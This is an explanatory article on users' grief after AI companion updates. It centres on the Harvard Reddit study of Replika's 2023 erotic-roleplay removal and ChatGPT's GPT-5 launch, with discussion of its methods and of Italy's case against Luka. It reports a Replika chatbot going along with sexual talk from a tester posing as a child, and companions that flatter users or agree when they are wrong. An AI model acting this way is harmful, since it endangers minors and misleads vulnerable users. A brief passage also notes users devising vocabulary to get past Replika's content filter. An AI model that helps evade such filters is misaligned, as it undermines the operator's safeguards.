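# Grief after AI companions change: the 2026 Harvard study and the cases around it

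## What an AI companion is and what an update can change

An AI companion is a chatbot that a user treats as a friend, confidant or partner. They converse by text or voice, and over weeks or months the conversations can become as regular and intimate as those in a human relationship. The company that runs the chatbot can change it at any time, usually for everyone at once, and some users react as they would to a death or a breakup. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, describes research on two such events by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. De Freitas said that after an update, users felt their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

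An update here means any change a company makes to the system behind its chatbot. Companies also retire models, withdrawing one while the service continues with others, and occasionally shut down a whole companion service.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Some companies sell chatbots specifically for companionship. Replika, an app made by Luka, gives each user one continuing companion whose name and appearance the user picks. Character.AI offers many characters to talk to. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants meant for searching, writing, coding and planning, but many people also confide in them.

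People often become attached to an AI without setting out to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a friendship at work. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains a little about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic answer. Next time the complaint comes sooner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) found the same drift from practical use to companionship in 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Relationships with ChatGPT and coping with updates and loss were two of the forum's six main themes. The researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, so their sample shows what held the forum's attention but is weak evidence of how common each experience is.

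Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among people assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6 percent and the preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent. These preferences barely changed among people assigned non-personal topics. The preference for AI also rose by 9.5 percent among people with open-ended conversations, which is more telling because nobody had steered them towards personal topics. These are stated preferences, though, and people may not act on them.

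### How many people have one

According to Boles, 27 percent of Americans use chatbots "for personal matters like relationship advice, romantic chats, or social connection." The figure comes from a poll that Elon University ran in May 2026 with help from the Washington Post, which published it that September. In Newsday's reprint of the Post article, the category is "personal, emotional or social queries" and includes seeking entertainment.

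That addition matters a great deal. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the 27 percent are adult internet users who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the previous six months. One tick was enough, and somebody who had asked ChatGPT for limericks would count. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, give the exact question, "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?", and the share of these users who chose each answer:

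| Purpose | Share of the 27 percent |
|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% |
| Personal advice | 38% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% |
| Loneliness | 20% |
| Roleplaying scenarios | 17% |
| Romantic chat | 9% |

The same survey allows a narrower estimate. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45 percent of these users called it just a tool, and 17 percent said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Seventeen percent of 27 percent is a little under 5 percent of adult internet users. When asked simply whether they considered AI a friend, 31 percent said yes, or about 8 percent of adult internet users. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 4 percent of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. A better guess than one in four is therefore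 that between one in 25 and one in 12 US adults have an AI companion, which is still millions of people.

Most companion users in the Elon sample relied mainly on general assistants. Rainie and Husser found that 54 percent used ChatGPT most, 27 percent used Gemini and 1 percent used Character.AI. Replika was not on the list of answers, so the poll did not measure its use. OpenAI told the Post that "self-expression", which covers casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, made up 9 percent of ChatGPT messages in June. An update to ChatGPT therefore changes a product that people use mostly for other things.

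### The parts of a chatbot's personality

What a user experiences as a companion's personality comes from several parts working together, and the company can change each of them separately.

The model is the trained network that produces the replies. It takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training shapes habits such as how long its answers run, how readily it flatters, and whether it jokes. An ordinary conversation does not alter the model, so someone who has talked to a chatbot for two years may be using the same network as someone who opened an account this morning.

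The company's software places hidden instructions before the user's message. These might give the chatbot a name and a manner, rule out some topics, or call for short answers. Users can often add their own instructions, and 28 percent of the people in Rainie and Husser's survey had told their chatbot how to treat them.

Content filters are separate programs that check the user's message, the draft reply, or both. If a filter flags something, the software withholds the reply or replaces it with a stock sentence.

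Stored memories are notes about the user, or passages from old conversations, that the software saves and adds to the model's input. Without them, each conversation would start with no record of earlier ones. Shi and colleagues count this kind of memory among the features that can strengthen people's attachment to AI.

Suppose a woman called Ines has talked most evenings for a year with a companion she has named Wren. Tonight she writes that she is home, her interview went badly and she could do with a hug. The table gives Wren's usual reply and then, for each part of the companion, the reply she might get if that part changed.

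| What the company changed | Wren's reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Oh, Ines. Come here, big hug. And you practised all week for that museum job!" |
| The model | "I'm sorry the museum interview went badly, Ines. Sending a hug. Shall we list what went wrong and draft a follow-up email?" |
| The hidden instructions, with a new line against acting as a partner | "I'm sorry, Ines. I can't give hugs, but I can listen. Is there a friend you could call?" |
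| The filter, which now blocks physical affection | "Let's talk about something else." |
| The stored memories, now deleted | "Oh no, come here, big hug. What was the interview for?" |

Ines never sees the left-hand column, and she sees only one row of the right. A cool answer could come from a new model, an added instruction, or a filter that discarded a warmer draft. The question about the interview suggests lost memories, but it could also come from a new model that used intact notes poorly. Chatbots also usually pick words with some randomness, so the same message can get a warmer reply one day than the next even when nobody has changed anything. Asking Wren would not settle the cause, because the model has no log of what the engineers did. Unless the company has supplied that information, any explanation it gives is a plausible guess.

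When users ask for their companion back, how easily the company can restore it depends on what the update changed. The company can quickly delete a line of instructions or loosen a filter. It can restore an old model only if it kept a copy and is willing to pay for the computers that run it. Deleted memories may be impossible to recover.

### Attachment, grief and disappointment

Attachment is an emotional bond in which someone seeks comfort and security from a particular person or thing. Many regular users have no such bond. One respondent to the Elon survey said they would switch to a better AI tool "with zero emotional response", while another calls ChatGPT "Bestie" and considers it a friend.

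Those two people would probably react to an update very differently. Grief is the response to losing someone or something a person is attached to, and it commonly brings sadness, longing and anger. Customers feel disappointment when a product that used to work well gets worse. A rough test is whether a substitute would help. The disappointed customer will be content with a refund or a better rival, while the grieving user wants that one companion back and may find a cleverer replacement insulting. Anger fits both cases, so an angry post about an update is weak evidence of grief unless it also expresses loss or longing. A paying subscriber can also easily feel both cheated and bereaved.

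Two ideas from the study of grief fit these cases closely. An ambiguous loss is one without a clear ending, because whoever was lost is still partly present or might return. Families of missing people and of people with dementia experience it. After an update, the companion still answers with the same name and face, and the company might reverse its decision. Disenfranchised grief is grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. Someone mourning a chatbot may well be told that it was only software instead of receiving condolences. One person in the Elon survey found the idea of AI as anything personal "abhorrent".

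The survey does not measure either sort of grief. Rainie and Husser report that 38 percent of companion users agreed they would feel "a personal loss" if they could no longer interact with AI. But the question was about AI in general, so both a person who relies on it for work and a person in love could agree. Asked about losing the chance to talk to AI about personal matters, 24 percent said they would miss it a lot and 36 percent said they would not miss it at all.

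### When a companion seems to be someone else

Perceived identity change is a user's judgment that a companion is no longer the same individual, for example that a chatbot has become "someone else." The user's distress does not depend on whether the chatbot was ever an individual, which philosophers can dispute.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, studied this judgment about humans in five online experiments, testing which mental changes make people say that somebody is no longer the same person. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has had a partial brain transplant. Depending on the version, Jim wakes up mentally unchanged, or has lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires, or his moral conscience. Readers then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).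 The average rating was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 for the Jim who could not recognise objects, 3.7 for both loss of memories and loss of desires, and 4.8 for loss of conscience. Only loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral point of 4, towards disagreement that he was still Jim.

In another of the experiments, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 percent. Moral traits averaged 60.7 percent, personality traits 51.8 and memories 39.2. The moral traits included empathy and politeness as well as criminality. Ratings for memories varied widely. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4, and forgetting how to ride a bike 20.4. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of this research, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful.

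The pill experiment was hypothetical, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) next surveyed 248 people close to a real patient with one of three diseases. Most described a spouse or partner. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and social restraint, Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. On a five-point scale of whether the patient was "still the same person underneath", the averages were 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. In a statistical model of the mental and behavioural changes that the three diseases share, change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss had no measurable effect, and neither did change in personality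 traits unrelated to morality, although such traits had ranked second in the pill experiment.

Perceived identity change also accounted for the link between a patient's moral decline and the damage to the relationship. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so the damage could have come first. A wife might see her husband as a stranger because their marriage had soured. The researchers tested this reverse order and found weaker links, which somewhat supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it.

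Nobody in these studies was judging a chatbot. If the results apply to chatbots, Ines should be less shaken by the version of Wren that forgot the museum but still offered a hug than by the version that changed the subject. The results may not carry over, because a husband with dementia still has his face and voice. A text chatbot has little besides its words to recognise, so shared memories may count for more.

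The philosopher Kevin Tobia found in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* that improvements and deteriorations affect judgments of identity differently, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. With chatbots, the company and the user may disagree about the direction. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering will probably call that an improvement, while a user who took the flattery for kindness will think the companion has got worse.

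## The Harvard study: design, results and limits

De Freitas and his colleagues studied what people wrote on Reddit before and after two updates. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering. The researchers published their paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The figures below come from Boles's article about it in the Harvard Gazette.

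### What the researchers counted

The Harvard researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and the 30 days after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, and by its dominant emotion, such as anger, sadness, disgust or enjoyment. They also looked for explicit expressions of loss and mentions of mental health.

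These labels can separate posts that seem alike at first. The table shows imaginary posts about Wren, with the labels a careful reader would probably choose.

| Imaginary post | Valence | Dominant emotion | Loss? | Mental health? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I paid for a year and they gutted the app. Refund, please." | Negative | Anger | No | No |
| "Wren still answers, but she's gone. I miss her." | Negative | Sadness | Yes | No |
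| "Wren is gone and I can't cope." | Negative | Sadness | Yes | Yes |
| "Wren got me through being depressed last year. Now she's someone else." | Negative | Sadness | Yes | Yes |
| "It finally stops agreeing with everything I say." | Positive | Enjoyment | No | No |

The share of negative posts measures displeasure of every kind. It includes posts from subscribers who want refunds as well as from users grieving for an AI companion. The loss label comes closer to measuring grief. The mental health label is also broad, covering both people in crisis now and people recalling past depression.

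### How far the forums' mood shifted

Negative posts became much more common in both communities.

| Community | Negative before | Negative after | Rise in percentage points | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | 25 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | 13 | 1.65 |

The last two columns can give different impressions, because a ratio makes any rise from a low base look large. A rise from 1 percent to 3 percent, for example, is a tripling but only two percentage points. Replika's negative share rose much more than ChatGPT's on both measures. It almost tripled, while ChatGPT's grew by about two thirds.

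The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika community and from 20 to 33 percent in the other, so Replika's rise was 12 points larger. Seven of those points come from Replika's lower share before its update, and five from its higher share afterwards. In both communities, most posts were still neutral or positive after the update.

Posts expressing loss-related sadness and anger also rose, again more strongly for Replika. Boles calls this consistent with the app's explicit focus on intimate relationships. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute about another of De Freitas's papers, provides some separate support for that reading. In one study it describes, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked the assistant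 below their human relationships.

But Replika's update also came abruptly and removed a feature outright, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. The forums probably differ too, since people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than companionship. Suppose people with a companion write 80 percent of the posts in a Replika forum and 10 percent in a ChatGPT forum, and an update turns half of those posts from neutral to negative. The negative share would rise by 40 percentage points in the Replika forum and by 5 in the ChatGPT forum, even though the companion users in both were equally upset. So the smaller rise for ChatGPT is weak evidence that people with a ChatGPT companion were less upset than those with a Replika companion.

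### How much of it was grief

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) gives a sense of the mixture. It studies Reddit's general ChatGPT forum, the largest kind of material available here.

During the week after GPT-5's launch, 1,332 posts, or 27.2 percent of the forum's total, contained at least one of three complaints. People expressed frustration with or hatred of a version of the product in 598 posts, objected to the removal of GPT-4o and their loss of control in 552, and wrote about lost, deleted or missing conversations in 370. Some posts contained more than one of these complaints.

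The researchers found emotional engagement in at least 406 of the complaints, or 30.5 percent of them and about 8 percent of everything posted that week. Many of the other complainers may just have been annoyed customers. Still, 30.5 percent is a lot for a general assistant. The researchers compare it with an estimate that 1.8 percent of ChatGPT use involves emotional engagement, and they take the difference as some evidence of how hard the change hit people. The comparison is loose, because emotionally engaged users may be more likely to post about a change. Using OpenAI's broader category of "self-expression", which covers 9 percent of messages, would also narrow the difference, but not close it.

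De Freitas's team found that, among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20 percent in the Replika community and 15 percent in the ChatGPT community also mentioned mental health, using terms like "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

These percentages are shares of the posts that express loss, not of all posts or of users. For example, if 100 of 1,000 posts after an update express loss, and 20 percent of those 100 mention mental health, that makes 20 posts, or 2 percent of the total. One person might have written five of them, and the many users who never post on Reddit are not counted.

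It would also help to know how often the same people mention mental health when nothing has happened to their companion. Someone who started using Replika because of depression might well mention it in any long post. Without that baseline, the 20 percent figure shows that talk of loss and mental health often occurred together, but not how much of the distress the update caused. The two percentages are fairly close, however, even though the overall rise in negativity was much larger for Replika. This may be because people who mourn a ChatGPT companion write much as Replika's mourners do, but there are fewer of them in the ChatGPT forums.

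### What a before-and-after comparison can show

De Freitas describes the two updates as natural experiments. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define these as events outside a researcher's control that divide a population into groups with different exposure to something. One of their examples is the minimum price per unit of alcohol that the Scottish government set in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland with trends in England, which had no similar policy, to gauge what might have happened in Scotland without the minimum price.

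Boles describes no comparison group like England for the Reddit study, which compares one month with the next. The nearest design in Craig and colleagues' classification is probably the repeated cross section, in which researchers sample a population before and after an event but don't necessarily reach the same people. Craig and colleagues warn that this can bias the comparison.

Even so, the timing strongly suggests that the updates played some part in the rise in negative posts. Slow trends, such as a gradual souring on AI, could hardly triple the share of such posts from one month to the next. The same pattern also appeared at two companies, two and a half years apart, so a coincidence would have had to happen twice.

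It is harder to say how much of the rise was specifically about a changed companion, because people complain about new models for many reasons. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examines Reddit reactions to several releases and paraphrases some of them. One user compared GPT-5 to a "Stepford version" of its former self, which sounds like perceived identity change. Another complained that GPT-5 had hallucinated twice in one session and then pretended to have read a story. After the later release of GPT-5.1, someone reported that it had been producing nonsense all day. Some part of ChatGPT's 13-point rise probably reflects the complaints that follow many releases, and researchers could estimate that part by measuring the usual rise after other launches.

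Advance publicity for GPT-5 may also have skewed the share of negative posts before its release. If people spent July looking forward to it, that share may have been unusually low and the rise would exaggerate the effect, whereas if they were dreading it, the rise would understate the effect. This is less of a problem for the Replika results, because Replika's users had less warning.

A comparison group would deal with some of these problems. Suppose that in the same two months the negative share in the forum of a companion app that had no update rose from 15 to 20 percent. Subtracting those 5 points from Replika's 25-point rise would leave 20 points that the general mood could not explain. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two forums would have moved in parallel if Luka had changed nothing. A suitable forum could be hard to find, because unhappy Replika users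 might move to the rival app and complain there, which would raise the negative share in the comparison forum and hide part of the effect.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) shows that the method can work with Reddit data. The researchers matched users on their estimated likelihood of taking up a companion chatbot, then compared how their language changed over time. The effects were mixed and included greater expression of grief. They studied the effects of engaging with companions, so the result does not isolate the effect of an update. It does suggest some caution about attributing any increase in companion users' grief language to an update.

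### Who is posting

The people who post after an update may not be the same people who posted before it.

A hypothetical forum has 1,000 posts in the month before an update, and 130 of them are negative. That is 13 percent, the same share as in the Replika community. The next month, the same people again write 870 neutral or positive posts and 130 negative ones, but other people add 403 negative posts. Now 533 of the 1,403 posts, or 38 percent, are negative. The share has risen by 25 percentage points even though nobody in the original group has changed their mood.

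The extra posts could come from several kinds of people. Some might be users who had chatted happily with a companion for months and never felt the need to post until it changed. Their distress would be real, and the update would have caused it. Others might have disliked the app all along, or have come to the forum after reading about the controversy. It is also possible that nobody new posted, and that the people who wrote the original 130 negative posts started posting about four times as often.

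A drop in neutral or positive posts can have a similar effect. If people wrote 658 fewer of them and the number of negative posts stayed at 130, the negative posts would make up 38 percent of the remaining 342. In a forum that began at 20 percent negative, as the ChatGPT community did, about 194 extra negative posts per 1,000 original posts would raise the share to 33 percent.

There is good evidence that big events change who takes part in online discussion. In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016) examined all English-language tweets that mentioned Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in the three months before the 2012 US election. The candidates' share of Twitter discussion rose roughly eight- to tenfold on the days of the presidential debates. Men's share of those tweets fell by 8 percentage points on the day of the first debate,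 and people posted more often than usual. The share of tweets containing a link fell from 62 percent the day before that debate to 12 percent on the day itself.

The most active 10 percent of users also produced 70 percent of the tweets, and the most active 1 percent produced 40 percent. Diaz and colleagues concluded that a shift in sentiment in unadjusted data is more likely to come from changes in who is posting than from a change of opinion within a stable group. The problem may be smaller for Replika, because an update to it attracts a much narrower public than a presidential debate. But GPT-5 was big enough news to bring in many outsiders.

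Researchers can check for this by tracking who wrote each post. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied Voat, a site that received waves of users after Reddit banned some of its communities. They labelled people as newcomers if their first activity in a community came after the latest ban, and as existing users if it came before. Newcomers made up 60 to 80 percent of active users in most periods, so a simple average would have mainly reflected their posts. They also averaged each person's posts for the month before averaging across people, so that prolific users wouldn't dominate the result.

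The same split would help explain the Replika result. If negativity rose by about 25 points among people who were already posting in January 2023, newcomers could not explain the rise. A much smaller rise among them would suggest that the update mostly drew new people into the forum. Even this check would miss people who deleted the app in disappointment and never posted again. Boles reports only one total for all the posts, so the 25 points are best read as a change in the forum's conversation, not as a sign that a quarter of Replika's users turned against it.

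### De Freitas's own caveats

De Freitas told Boles that the research captures linguistic markers and is not a clinical assessment. A clinician would want to know whether someone who writes "I can't cope" is sleeping, eating and going to work, and whether the feeling lasts. Someone might also write "suicide" while sharing a helpline number with other mourners. The word counts can show that a subject came up more often, but not how many people became ill.

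Errors in classifying posts make a change look smaller if the error rates stay constant. For example, if a method misses a tenth of the negative posts and wrongly labels a tenth of the others as negative, a true rise of 30 percentage points appears as 24. Errors could exaggerate the change if they became more frequent after the update, for instance because contented users started quoting other people's complaints to rebut them.

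He also pointed out that Reddit users are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users. This limits how far the percentages apply to anyone else. The Elon University poll, which did not recruit from fan forums, suggests a milder reaction, since only about a quarter of its companion users expected to miss these conversations a lot.

Finally, he cautions that those who reacted strongly might have had "fewer offline friends, maybe", which might explain the effects. He suspects "a combination of that and how the apps are designed", and predicts that these users would react more extremely than the average person.

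Loneliness alone doesn't explain the timing well. A user with few friends in February presumably had few in January too, so something else must have caused the change between the two months. But loneliness could easily explain why one user was devastated and another was unbothered. On this view, which is compatible with what De Freitas says, the update triggers the grief and a person's circumstances affect how badly it hurts.

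The design of the apps could make attachment more likely. In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), an interview about his earlier research, De Freitas said that companion apps feel like people, offer validation and personal support, and adapt closely to each user, sometimes even agreeing when the user is wrong. Habits of use seem to matter as well as personality, because talking about assigned personal topics in the 28-day ChatGPT experiment made people keener to discuss such things with an AI. Still, comparing Replika users with ChatGPT users cannot separate the effects of design from those of personality, because people choose which app to download.

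A company could separate them much better by releasing an update to randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart. Those still waiting would form a comparison group with, on average, as many friends as those who had the update. Craig and colleagues list phased introduction among the common opportunities for natural experiments. They also recommend combining numbers with interviews, which can uncover reasons that a count of posts would miss. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) combines more than 41,000 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners with survey responses from 43 people and a set of interviews. Among other things, the researchers examined how users try to recover a companion.

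### Is attachment itself the problem?

De Freitas told Boles that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and that it can give people a sense of security and support that makes them more resilient. He worries, however, that it leaves them vulnerable to a company's decisions. He made much the same argument in his 2025 interview with the Harvard Gazette, saying that talking to an AI companion for a short time each day reduces loneliness, at least temporarily, and that having one can cushion the pain of social rejection. But he also described users who keep returning to an app after it has harmed their mental health, which he called dysfunctional emotional dependence.

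De Freitas's more recent working paper draws on attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain human bonds. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, attachment has four markers. People try to stay close to the other (proximity maintenance), feel distress when the other is lost or unavailable (separation distress), turn to the other for comfort under stress (safe haven), and gain enough security from the relationship to function and explore on their own (secure base). De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show evidence of all four. He also argues that attachment becomes dysfunctional when the companion responds inconsistently, as can happen after an abrupt update.

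Other psychologists are less convinced that the word fits. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can be personally meaningful but conclude that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe involvement as a wide spectrum.

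The Reddit posts are mainly evidence of separation distress. This is hard to observe while a companion is working normally, because users can open the app at any hour. An update separates them from it. People who write that their companion is gone and that they want it back are showing something that looks very much like this marker. The posts are much weaker evidence of a secure base. To test for that, researchers would need to follow people before their companion changed and see whether they coped better with the rest of their lives.

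## Replika, February 2023: the removal of erotic roleplay

Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Luka, built the forerunner of Replika after her friend Roman Mazurenko died suddenly. Rocha recounts in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (2025) that Kuyda collected his text conversations with her and others and used them to make a chatbot that wrote like him. Luka released Replika in 2017, promoting it first as a copy of the user and later as a companion "who cares".

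By early 2023, Luka claimed 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make the chatbot a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. Many also used it for erotic roleplay, writing out sexual scenes with the chatbot.

People disagree about how much Luka used sex to sell the app. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Tong that the company emphasized sexual content once it saw that this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this, saying that Luka had never promised adult content and had only briefly run "NSFW" advertisements, alongside an experiment in which Replikas sent users "hot selfies". The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reported that users kept copies of the advertisements as proof that Luka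 had lured them in. Rocha found that Luka had promoted erotic roleplay so heavily in the months before the update that many users complained about it on Reddit, so subscribers had good reason to think it was part of what they were paying for.

### The Italian order

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. This amounted to a ban, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. Pollina and Coulter (2023) also called it a ban in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

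The Garante's main concern was children. According to its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were underage. The chatbot also gave children replies that the Garante considered utterly inappropriate. Rocha recounts that Guido Scorza, a member of the authority's board, had posed as an 11-year-old and asked about sex. By his account, the chatbot went along with it until a pop-up asked him to pay for more.

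The Garante also worried about emotionally vulnerable adults. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, and the Garante reasoned that an app designed to affect people's moods could increase the risk to these adults.

The order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to remove sexual content. Luka complied by blocking the app there, so Italian users lost their companions altogether. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic roleplay for everyone else.

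Kuyda told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with Italy or investor pressure. She said she wanted to set safety standards and draw the line at "PG-13 romance". Rocha presumes that Luka was trying to avoid further trouble with regulators. The timing supports her, since users in other countries began reporting changes soon after the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records that Luka also cited its limits on sexual conversations when it asked the Garante to lift the order in March 2023. That is weaker evidence of a motive, because a company in that position would mention anything that might help its case. The order probably at least hastened the removal, but nobody outside Luka has shown that it was the cause.

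### Why a filter could feel like a rejection

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had been talking to a Replika called Lily Rose for three years, and the two were "married" in the app. Tong reports that the chatbot started rebuffing him one day in early February. When users suggested anything sexual, their Replikas answered, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

The filter message read like a partner's refusal. It appeared in the chat as the companion's own reply, and "we're both comfortable" implies that the companion has feelings about the matter and would rather not. If Luka had instead shown a notice saying that it had switched off erotic roleplay, users would still have lost something they valued, but they would have known immediately that the company had taken it away. The reply also came just after the user had made an advance, when a refusal stings most. Because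 the companion's name, face and shared history with the user were unchanged, users could easily take the refusal for a change of heart.

Rocha notes that the changes extended beyond sex to other parts of everyday conversation, and that particular words could trigger a scripted reply. Such a filter can easily misclassify tenderness as a sexual advance. One user quoted in PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* mourned "a loving companion who was happy and excited to see me", and missed mental as well as physical affection. If Strohminger and Nichols's findings carry over to chatbots, a companion that abruptly turns cold might seem like a different individual even if it remembers everything.

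Butterworth called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self". He sometimes caught glimpses of the old Lily Rose before the chatbot turned cold again, which closely fits the idea of an ambiguous loss. His grief was also disenfranchised. He told Tong that the worst part was the isolation, and asked, "How do I tell anyone around me about how I'm grieving?" He found some company on the forums, where he met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot. The two began texting and roleplaying together.

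Problems other than the loss of erotic roleplay also upset Replika users. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts about Replika from 2023 and 2024, and 4,401 comments. They found that both bugs and new restrictions left users feeling as though a real companion had betrayed or abandoned them. About half of the posts were the forum's top posts of 2023, so strong reactions are probably overrepresented.

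### "Nanny messages" and the company's voice

Rocha, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how people discussed the removal of erotic roleplay on the main Replika forum, which had 79,000 members. She read their existing posts, including screenshots of their chats, and did not question anyone.

She concluded that a chatbot seems real to its users when its language seems human, which to them means slang, typos, jokes, strong feelings and details specific to that user and chatbot. Replika encouraged this impression by copying how its user typed, so someone who wrote "yesssss" could get stretched-out words back.

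The company's text was formal and sometimes sounded like a lawyer's. When it appeared in the middle of an intimate conversation, users felt that someone else had cut in. Rocha calls this heteroglossia, the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for the presence of several voices in one piece of language. On the forum, "Replika" could mean the company or a user's own companion, and people judged from the style which one was talking. One user told a Replika, "I hate your creators very much", received a stiff scripted reply, and posted the screenshot as "Propaganda from Luka".

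Users called the refusals "nanny messages" and taught one another to recognise and avoid them. One person described working out a new vocabulary with a Replika to get past the filter. Another asked people not to berate their companions for what the filter produced. According to Reissman's article about Rocha's research, *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, users also advised each other to be gentle and to reassure their chatbots that the messages were "not their fault". The forum's moderators posted mental health resources.

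In this way of talking, the companion still loves the user and the company is keeping them apart, so the user has been separated from the companion rather than rejected by it. This belief may well have spared some people the feeling of being spurned, and it directed their anger at the company, which had made the decision. It could also have made the loss harder to get over, because someone who thinks a loved one is trapped behind a filter has a reason to keep checking whether they are back.

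The users' account of the software is about half right. The filter could interrupt what the model would otherwise have written. But Luka was also responsible for the voice users took to be their companion's, since it had trained the model, and some of Replika's ordinary replies were scripts by writers, psychologists and poets. Users seem to have objected to scripts mainly when they sounded scripted. Rocha observes that users' skill at spotting the corporate voice counts against the fear that companies will use companions to manipulate people. This is only mildly reassuring, because users could catch only the scripts that clashed with their companion's style.

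She closely read selected posts, so her evidence shows how some people interpreted the update, but not how many shared that interpretation.

### The old version returns

On Friday 24 March 2023, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Motherboard reported the same cut-off date. "This abrupt change was incredibly hurtful", Kuyda wrote, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). She said the only way to make up for the loss was to give users their partners back "exactly the way they were". People who had signed up later would not get erotic roleplay, but Luka planned a separate app for romantic relationships for them.

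The announcement came about seven weeks after the removal. The Harvard study covered posts for only 30 days after the update, so the rise in negative posts, from 13 to 38 percent, came before Luka offered users a way to return to the earlier version.

The next day, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched. The option was only a day old, and many eligible users had probably stopped using the app or never tried erotic roleplay, so the low percentage is weak evidence that few people had cared. If nearly all of the 2 million users were eligible, 2 percent would be 40,000 people.

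Butterworth was one of them. He switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning and told Reuters that it felt "wonderful to have her back". He now also worried that the developers would forget about her and leave her an obsolete model.

### The fine

The case in Italy continued for two more years. In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on several conditions, including an age check at registration and a waiting period so that children who were refused could not immediately try again with a different date of birth. Luka said that its paid version for Italy would be romantic but not sexual.

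In April 2025, the Garante found that Luka had broken European data protection law. As of 2 February 2023, the company had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no way of checking users' ages. The Garante announced a fine of 5 million euros that May in a press release, *AI*, and opened an investigation into how Luka had trained its model. An appeal was pending at the time.

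The newer age checks also had flaws. Users could change their date of birth after registering without another check, so a child who had lied to get in could later enter their real age and keep the account. The 24-hour waiting period did not work in a browser's private mode.

These infringements all concerned how Luka handled data and kept children out, not how it changed users' companions, so the distress of adults like Butterworth played no part in the case.

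### Was the distress there before?

Some of the people who grieved in February 2023 may have been struggling already. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yunhao Yuan of Aalto University and colleagues compared the Reddit activity of 1,984 Replika users in the year before and the year after each first posted in a Replika forum.

The researchers assembled three comparison groups: 5,849 people from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude; 5,657 from forums about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants; and 6,770 from forums about films or cute animals. People in the last group had no first post about an AI, so the researchers gave each of them a random placebo date.

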